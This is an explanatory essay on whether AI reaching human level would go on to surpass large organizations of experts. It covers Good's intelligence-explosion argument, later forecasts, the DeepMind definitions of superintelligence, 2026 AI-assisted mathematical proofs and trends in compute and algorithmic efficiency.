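# Whether AI would keep improving from human level until it surpasses large organizations of human experts

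## What the question asks and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as a person, and superintelligence (ASI) usually means a system far beyond that. Writers have drawn both lines in different places. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, was published in June 2026 and has since been revised. It puts AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence above large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The question is whether AI that matched a typical person would keep improving until it outperformed whole research fields and large companies.

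Suppose a company has trained a system about as capable as a typical person. At some tasks it would be much better than any person, as AI systems already are. The company can make copies, each of which has the original's skills and memories and needs only computing power to run, while another human expert takes decades to raise and educate. The company could run thousands of copies or, with enough chips, millions. It could also speed them up on better hardware and set them to work on AI research. AI capability might then level off, climb at roughly the pace of recent years, or accelerate.

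### How developers make and run AI systems

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train them in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next piece of a vast amount of human-made text and other data, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly after each error to reduce it. Developers then fine-tune the network using examples of good answers to instructions and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and the procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. According to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after pretraining have recently begun to match and overtake it in computing power used. Unlike pretraining, which draws on existing human writing, reinforcement learning needs only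 tasks and a way to score them.

Developers then freeze the parameters and put the model to use. The model can look up documents or its own notes, but it does not learn from a day's work as an employee would. Its parameters change only when the developer trains it again. Learning on the job, or continual learning, is one of the abilities Genewein and colleagues think AI still needs to reach human level.

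Test-time compute is the computing power a finished model uses to work on a problem. Models do better with more of it, for example by reasoning longer or by producing many attempts and picking the best. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, to work through a long task by acting, reading the result and acting again. An AI collective is a group of many agents working on shared goals.

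AI progress comes from better algorithms as well as more chips. Better algorithms get the same result with less computing power, so forecasters multiply the amount of computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms and call the product effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year.

### Good's argument

The classic argument that improvement would run far past human level comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

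1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", if it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

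In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought machines might instead hit a ceiling and remain merely very useful for tasks such as information retrieval, but that the odds were against it. In 1965 he forecast more loosely that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one. This suggests that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but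 it is little evidence about what would happen after that.

The weak point is the fourth step. It requires each machine to improve on the last by enough to drive the next round, a premise Good left unstated. If the gains shrink quickly enough, they add up to almost nothing. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called this premise the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

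Even if every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, the total improvement depends on whether the gains shrink. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. In Chalmers's example of failure, the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, and the total increase never exceeds about 21%.

The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not much better designers. Chalmers replies that the thesis does not have to hold forever or for every kind of system, as long as one kind can sustain the gains for enough rounds to reach superintelligence. This is a fair reply, but whether any system can do so has to be settled by measurement, and in 1965 there was nothing to measure. The argument also leaves open how long a round takes, which could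 be days or decades.

### From Good to Google DeepMind

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, estimated the cost and duration of AI's progress. His milestones run from a machine with roughly one person's problem-solving capacity, through one equal to the whole community of computer scientists, to one with many times that community's capacity. People have therefore been comparing AI with organizations, as well as with individuals, for at least forty years.

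Solomonoff expected copying to lead from one milestone to the next. Transferring the first machine's memory to a second would cost very little compared with training the first, so he expected ten thousand duplicates within about ten years. These artificial computer scientists would then help to improve computers. Once there were as many of them as human computer scientists, the cost of computing would halve every two years instead of every four, and after that faster still. With his figures, the equations reached infinity in about 11 years. He took this as a sign that they break down near that point, and predicted only growth by a factor of at least 100. The critical assumption, by his own account, was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which would eventually require undiscovered technologies.

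In this calculation, the acceleration comes from the number of machines and their falling cost, so no single machine has to be smarter than a human scientist. Chalmers accordingly distinguishes a "speed explosion", in which faster computers shorten the time needed to design still faster ones, from Good's intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other, although they would reinforce each other.

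The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983 and brought it into wider use with a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and saw no reason why it would not create still more intelligent successors, each in less time than the last. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) reached a larger public and forecast human-level AI by 2030. The word has since caused some confusion because Kurzweil emphasized accelerating technological change in general, Vinge emphasized a horizon past which people cannot predict, and Good emphasized the feedback loop. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others.

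Chalmers rewrote the argument as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The premises are that there will be human-level AI, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and that AI vastly more intelligent than any human will follow soon after that. Each holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to prevent the next step. The second premise fills a gap in Good's argument, which began with a machine already more intelligent than the cleverest person and so did not explain how AI would get there from an ordinary human level. Chalmers argues that people will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, and will then extend it.

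He also showed that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires only some ability that can be used to improve itself, and programming is a plausible candidate. Other abilities would then rise only as far as they correlate with that one. This matters when comparing AI with a large organization, which does many things besides programming.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had meanwhile made the period after human-level AI a topic in its own right. In his late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he asked how fast superintelligence would follow, and defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Brundage (2015) judged clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature, described the speed of the transition as the effort going into improving a system divided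 by the difficulty of improving it. This is close to Good's missing premise, since an explosion requires the effort to grow faster than the difficulty. Genewein and colleagues study the same period, but compare AI with large groups of experts instead of the best individual brains and consider more ways AI could reach that level.

### Four pathways past human level

Good described one route, in which machines design better machines. Genewein and colleagues describe four.

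Developers could keep adding computing power, training larger models on more data and running them for longer on each problem. This is the only pathway with a historical record to extrapolate from. That record leaves uncertain how much ability additional computing power would add above human level, and how long there would be enough money, energy and data to continue.

Researchers could also find new methods, such as an architecture or training procedure that learns from far less data. Genewein and colleagues distinguish such breaks from the current approach from gradual additions to it, which they say include continual learning. They consider the breaks nearly impossible to forecast.

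AI collectives are a third possibility. Many copies working together might do what no single copy could, as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. The collective could then surpass large organizations of human experts even if each system in it stayed at human level. Good had already remarked that linked machines would have an advantage over human committees, which depend on slow speech. But in a note to the same essay, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organize, as businesses and countries can be too large.

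The remaining pathway, recursive self-improvement, is closest to Good's argument. AI does part or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. In the narrow sense, this means better code and chip designs. Genewein and colleagues add two looser forms. In one, AI produces data and knowledge that later systems build on, and in the other, specialization within a collective frees resources for further growth. They think the process could explode, taper off fairly quickly or do anything in between.

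Progress can happen on all four pathways at once, and the gains can multiply. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more copies, which can do more AI research and may find another efficient algorithm. But a shortage of computing power would hold back several pathways at once, because collectives need chips to run on and automated researchers need chips for their experiments.

### Whether, how fast and by what route

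Arguments about this often conflate three questions: whether AI would surpass large organizations of experts at all, how soon after reaching human level it would do so, and whether it would do so through an intelligence explosion. That term now means a period in which recursive self-improvement produces years' worth of AI progress in months or less.

AI could surpass large organizations of human experts without an intelligence explosion, if chips and algorithms kept improving at ordinary rates while companies ran larger and larger collectives of AI systems. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. A good argument against an explosion therefore doesn't show that AI would stay near human level. An explosion could also begin but stall before AI surpassed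 large organizations, because the gains from using AI to improve AI might shrink quickly. So even proof that AI is speeding up AI research wouldn't show that the acceleration would last.

Genewein and colleagues are fairly confident that AI will not plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives. They do not think anyone can reliably forecast today how fast it will improve. AI's contribution to research may grow exponentially, but so may the effort each advance requires, and the outcome depends on the difference between the two rates. That difference is hard to measure early on, when a forecast would be most useful.

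Other specialists are divided. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. There was broad agreement that an intelligence explosion is possible, and none on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. Because the participants began from different assumptions about how AI research works, Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the dispute. Anyone who wants to judge the matter does better to estimate the parts separately, where a disagreement is easier to locate. In order, the estimates are:

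1. What performance would count as surpassing a large organization of experts.
2. How much ability more computing power would buy.
3. How much a collective gains from additional AI workers, and on which tasks.
4. Whether AI can learn what no human expert knows.
5. How much AI already speeds up AI research.
6. Whether each round of self-improvement yields enough to drive the next.
7. How far experiments, training time and chip factories would slow the loop.
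8. How likely governments, companies or the public are to slow it deliberately.
9. What probabilities and dates follow from the other eight together.

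## Deciding what would count as surpassing a large organization of experts

Computers have outperformed experts at particular tasks for decades, so the claim that AI surpasses a large organization of experts means little unless it specifies the tasks, the experts and the margin. Genewein and colleagues specify them with an imaginary contest. Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology, textbooks and other knowledge available in 2010. The AI system gets the same problem and perhaps a tenth of the time. It counts as superintelligent if it reliably beats such groups in virtually every domain of human activity.

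The human side of the comparison is about the size of a specialized research field or a large corporation. Even 10,000 people, the low end of the range, would put in 100,000 years of work between them. Genewein and colleagues also assume that these people are better organized than any real institution. The standard is the best that people recruited from the whole population could achieve, whether through one brilliant individual or a team of the ideal size, so an AI system can't surpass it just because large groups coordinate badly. The AI side may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. Systems that are superhuman in only one domain don't count, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

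The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. If they could use the latest tools, the standard would rise every year, and in the extreme case they could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues think a decade of work with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one. This seems a safe assumption, since AI researchers had increasingly fast chips throughout the 2010s and still did not reach human-level AI.

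A drawback of the fixed date is that a system trained in 2026 has learned from sixteen more years of human research than its opponents, so part of its advantage may be due to the people who did that research.

### Other places to draw the line

Bostrom measured superintelligence against the best individual brains. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do some things worse than one person, such as holding a conversation. In the DeepMind comparison, those organizations are what AI has to surpass. A system could be smarter than any single scientist and still achieve less than a research field, which can try hundreds of approaches at once.

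Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, graded AI systems in *Levels of AGI* (2023) by how well and how broadly they perform. The scale, restated in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5. A "Virtuoso" system at level 4 performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" one at level 5 outperforms everyone. Genewein and colleagues equate their human-level AGI with level 2, "Competent", although that level refers to the median skilled adult, not the median person. They define superintelligence much like level 5, except that it must also outperform experts working together. A system that only matched experts at everything would fall between their definitions of human-level AGI and superintelligence.

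The scale treats breadth more crudely than performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that it sorts systems only into narrow and general, and they proposed five levels of generality instead. The objection has become more pressing because a system that is superhuman across mathematics and programming but ordinary elsewhere fits neither category.

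Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, human obsolescence. A system passes if a large group of people working with it would do no better than the system alone. In chess, for example, a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but for some years afterwards a strong player using a chess program could still beat the program alone. If AI can greatly extend people's abilities, this test could be much harder to pass than the contest with the experts of 2010. Genewein and colleagues prefer the contest. They warn that the word "obsolescence" is misleading, because even if people could add no useful thinking, they would still be needed to put the system to work on things they find worthwhile.

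### A general score for intelligence

All these definitions use people as the yardstick. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked on *From AGI to ASI*, proposed one that does not in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent's intelligence is its average performance over every task a computer could simulate, with simpler tasks counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

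- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a small world with a task in it. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
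- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

The score measures intelligence on a continuous scale. An agent that earns slightly more in one environment, and no less in the others, scores slightly higher, and the formula gives human level no special status. A typical person would be at one point on the scale and a research field at a higher one. Genewein and colleagues therefore see no need to define exact thresholds for AGI and superintelligence, provided that the distance between them is large. But the fact that the scale is continuous doesn't show that moving up it is easy.

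AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, is at the top. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives simpler ones higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores when it expects the information to bring more reward later. Another agent may do better in a particular environment, but none has a higher average reward when environments are weighted by their initial probabilities.

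Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can carry out its calculation. Finding the shortest program for an environment means trying all the shorter candidates, some of which run forever, and no general method can identify those in advance. Programs can only approximate AIXI from below, improving with more computing power. In the crudest versions, steady gains in intelligence require explosive growth in computing power. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that the score is also computable only in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. They tried a prototype on simple artificial agents, which is far easier than comparing a research institute with a language model.

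Critics mostly object to averaging over all computable tasks. The tasks people care about, such as treating cancer or running a railway, are a tiny and unusual part of that set, so an agent could score well on the rest and still be useless to people. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this objection. One could restrict the set to tasks people care about, but someone would have to choose them, and a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

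The weights are also open to dispute, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists usually ignore. But a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about 10^30, enough to change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter justify favoring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this justification.

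Genewein and colleagues do not mean the score literally, so none of this much weakens their use of it. The score gives a reason to think the scale continues past human level, but it cannot show whether a particular system has overtaken a particular organization.

### Limits on any system

A system that beat every human organization would still face limits, some of them physical. No signal travels faster than light, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy (about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature), and a finite space can hold only so much information. Experiments on living things, economies and societies can go only as fast as their subjects respond, unless a simulation can replace them, and building things takes time and materials. Measurements have finite precision, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast a chaotic system such as the weather.

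Other limits are mathematical. For the large class of problems called NP-hard, no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists. In logic, no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can settle every question about arithmetic.

Yet the known limits rarely show whether a particular feat is possible. They don't show, for instance, whether AI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the preindustrial climate, which are feats Genewein and colleagues mention. The physical limits on computing are far beyond present machines, and the limits from complexity theory mostly concern the worst case. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of points is NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found the provably shortest tour of 85,900 points.

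The same ceilings apply to human organizations, so AI's room to surpass experts in a domain depends on how far below the ceiling they perform. Experts at noughts and crosses already play perfectly, and perfect play always ends in a draw, so AI can't beat them. This is one reason to require victory in "virtually all" domains rather than all. In 2026, it turned out that experts had left a great deal of room for improvement in mathematics.

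### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, says that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

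Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

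This result should be compared with 167 years of human work in number theory. Few people expected the answer so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that any more of the Millennium Prize problems, which include this one, would be solved by the end of the year.

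Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a 940-page attempt by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that appeared within hours of Alpöge's. Another expert had been reading the draft for months. By about eight hours after it went online, several people had reported problems they had found in it using AI models.

Claude did not work alone, however. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16, and Torres describes months of repeated, expert-guided work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he had Claude start in a simpler setting and then directed it to another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to carry over a method that had proved an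 easier version of the hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Needing that expertise would fail the human-obsolescence test. It matters less for the contest with the 2010 experts, since one mathematician's guidance is small compared with 100,000 years of work.

### Computer science and cryptography

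Three other results concern the limits of computation. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from those in which almost none can. It is therefore also NP-hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate methods for many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

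On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This algebraic relative of the famous conjecture that P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The permanent adds up certain products of the entries, and the determinant is the same sum with minus signs on some of the products. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but if VP ≠ VNP, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

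A day later OpenAI settled how fast the work of multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) must grow with their size. The school method takes about n^3 steps for matrices with n rows, so doubling n means eight times the work. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. The AI-generated proof puts it at exactly 9/4, so doubling n means about 4.8 times the work. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method, which OpenAI had published in October.

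The human effort here is decades of work by specialists in a small field. It is harder to establish how much people helped the AI. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI has named no human author on the results it has posted since May, and a spokesperson described one paper as the work of everyone at the company. According to Torres, most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, which suggests little guidance during the work. But people had posed the problems and built the theory around them. The mathematician Tim Gowers said similarly of OpenAI's first well-known result, in May, that the model had used highly non-trivial human mathematics, although no person deserved credit for the solution.

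In cryptography, AI can be compared with a formal expert review. HAWK, a digital signature scheme for proving who sent a message, was designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert scrutiny. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

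These results easily meet the standard for speed, since sixty hours is far less than a tenth of two years and six weeks is far less than a tenth of ten years. They don't meet the standard for the size of the human competition, because no organization of the required kind ever existed. HAWK's reviewers had other candidates to examine, and the few number theorists who spent years on the Riemann hypothesis mostly worked separately and had other things to do. Nobody knows what tens of thousands of coordinated experts would have managed in a decade. They might well have found the flaw in HAWK. It is much less clear that they would have proved the Riemann hypothesis, since the best mathematicians of several generations had failed to.

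The 2010 date further complicates the comparison. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that Alpöge's argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, some of it presumably from after 2010. Lean dates from 2013. On the other hand, few if any people have mastered all that material, and an organization of specialists is meant to combine its members' knowledge to solve a problem.

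The contest also requires reliability, and a success rate can't be estimated without knowing how many problems of similar difficulty the companies' systems tried and failed to solve. Even so, there is strong evidence that AI now does better than existing human research communities at proving some of the hardest precisely stated theorems. That evidence makes it plausible that AI would also outperform a much larger, ideal community at that kind of task.

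### What the results leave untested

The DeepMind bar covers virtually all domains, and these results come from neighboring ones. Williams sets out two ways to read them. One is as a warning, since the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The other is that the ability to prove it may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

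Deciding between these readings requires broad tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from researchers at Google, begins with a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Testing an AI system against that list would at least show where it falls short. Indexes that combine many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, compare AI systems with one another, not with organizations.

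People can also check the 2026 results without being able to produce them, which is not true of most work. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and an attack on a signature scheme either works or doesn't. A large company has to choose which product to develop, whom to hire and when to abandon a failing project, and it may not learn for years, if ever, whether it chose well. No automatic checker exists for such decisions, and experts may not recognize work better than their own, so it is hard both to train AI to exceed human level and to test whether it has.

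Even in mathematics, the check covers less than it seems to. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another of OpenAI's results, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. They show that the Lean proof accompanying the result does not correspond to the written proof, so Lean had not verified the explanation that people would read.

Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The medalists accept that AI can solve major outstanding problems, but they consider solving problems only a "tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medalists argue that if AI companies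 use these problems as a benchmark and produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, solutions will stop being a sign of understanding and may even get in its way.

The Riemann proof fits this description. Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of it, and a prose version he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Maier says nobody can yet explain the proof from end to end. Experts in the field couldn't make sense of Alpöge's short outline, and one told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

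In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medalists. He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they do not fully understand. The human-made proof of the classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent, agrees with the medalists that understanding is the goal, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for output as well.

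Nguyen's argument supports a forecast of AI progress better than it supports the claim that AI has surpassed a research field. Further AI research could build on a verified theorem that no person understands. But a research field also explains its results, decides which questions are worth asking and trains people to continue the work, and a system that surpassed the field would have to do those things better too. The Riemann proof offers an early test, because Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, and both mathematicians and AI systems could attempt this. If an AI system produced a version of a few hundred pages that specialists could follow and use on other problems, the medalists' objection would be much weaker.

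## Working out what more computing power would buy

Developers can use more computing power to bring AI closer to that standard in two ways. They can make a system more capable, by training it more or letting it reason for longer, or they can run more and faster copies of a system they already have. The number of copies is much easier to forecast than the gain in ability, but both forecasts start from the growth of effective compute.

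### How fast effective compute grows

Genewein and colleagues arrive at tenfold growth a year by multiplying three trends:

- The computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year.
- Spending on computing hardware grows about 2.5 times a year.
- The efficiency of algorithms grows about 3 times a year, so each year a developer needs a third as much computing power to reach the same performance.

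The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

The figure for chips holds up well. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, that performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66, based on the chips' peak specifications. It notes that the gains were uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a forecast based on either period alone would have been badly wrong.

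Spending is harder to check because the number 2.5 is used in two places with different meanings. Epoch AI uses it for annual growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That figure already includes the improvement in chips, so multiplying it by 1.5 would count the improvement twice. Dividing it by 1.5 instead shows that real spending on chips has grown only about 1.7 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's sales table gives nearly the same growth rate, with spending of about $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. This rate is well below the ten-year average that Genewein and colleagues use.

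The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the supply of chips. It grew partly because developers put more chips into each run and ran them for longer.

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the three. Genewein and colleagues rely on studies of how much computation it takes to match the performance of an older system, such as the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet. That amount has fallen about threefold a year, and early studies of language models found something similar. They also cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues of about sixfold a year.

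Multiplying the low figures, 2.5 for new chips and 3 for algorithms, gives growth of 7.5 times a year. The high figures, 5 for the largest training runs and 6 for algorithms, give 30 times a year. Tenfold is a reasonable choice within that range, but after five years the low and high forecasts differ by a factor of about 1,000.

### More capable systems

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, for how a model's error falls as computing power rises. In pretraining, the error measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Over many orders of magnitude it has roughly followed a power law:

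error = k × C^(−a)

C is the computing power used in training, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from the data. The philosopher Toby Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes about a million times as much computing power. This means a is about 0.05, so each tenfold increase removes only about 11% of the error. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, halving the error takes six years, and halving it again takes another six.

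Ord calls this a pretty bad relationship, and that is hard to dispute for the error itself, but a lower error matters only because of what it lets a model do. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, wrote grammatical text that made little sense. Four years later, GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that GPT-4's training used 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2's. The whole difference between the two models therefore came with roughly one halving of the error. The next halving could bring a larger improvement or a much smaller one, because no known formula converts prediction error into the ability to run a laboratory or a company.

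Broad benchmarks don't settle how much AI would gain from more computing power either. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while effective compute has grown exponentially. This may not mean diminishing returns, because the points have no fixed value. A gain of 14 could mean a slightly better assistant at one level and a system that can finish a research project alone at another. Genewein and colleagues conclude that abilities could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between. They add that scaling laws have predicted well over limited ranges but have sometimes broken down.

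Ord also thinks that pretraining began to yield less in 2024. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4, and reports at the time described the company as disappointed. AI companies then turned to test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer on each task. A developer pays for a larger training run mostly once, but someone has to pay for longer reasoning on every task. Ord estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in pretraining with longer reasoning makes each use ten times as expensive. If an important level of ability required 10,000 times GPT-4's pretraining and companies reached it through reasoning alone, work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000. As an early example, he cites a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model, which wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that a person would do for less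 than $5.

This was a sound warning about cost, but progress didn't slow down. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 6 points a year with models that did not reason at length, and it rose more than twice as fast once reasoning models arrived. Costs also fall over time. If they fall fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, a 10,000-fold cost disadvantage would disappear in under seven years. Ord replies that costs must eventually stop falling, and that nobody knows at what level. AI could therefore match a large organization on some problem years before many people could afford to use it that way.

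### Cheaper copies

Copies of a fixed system don't depend on scaling laws. Suppose that investors lose patience and spending on chips stops growing. Better chips (1.5) and more efficient algorithms (3) would still cut the cost of a given piece of AI work about 4.5-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. A workload that needs $1 billion of computing power today would then cost:

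- about $250,000 after six years, because 4^6 is 4,096
- about $15,000 after eight years
- just under $1,000 after ten years

Small businesses, and later hobbyists, would be able to attempt things that only a large company can attempt today. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization", and it would happen even if the best systems stopped improving.

Prices have fallen faster than this. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of benchmark running costs, found that the price of a fixed level of performance dropped five- to tenfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Emberson and Roodman estimate that prices have fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. An older Epoch AI analysis found drops of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level, and the fastest drops were also the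 most recent.

However, prices can fall faster than costs for a while, because a company can accept smaller profits until none are left. *The Price of Progress* therefore looks separately at open models, which any company can download and serve, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. Genewein and colleagues take from that study a figure of about threefold a year for algorithms alone. This figure supports their fourfold cost estimate and is a reason not to extrapolate the 13-fold figure for a decade.

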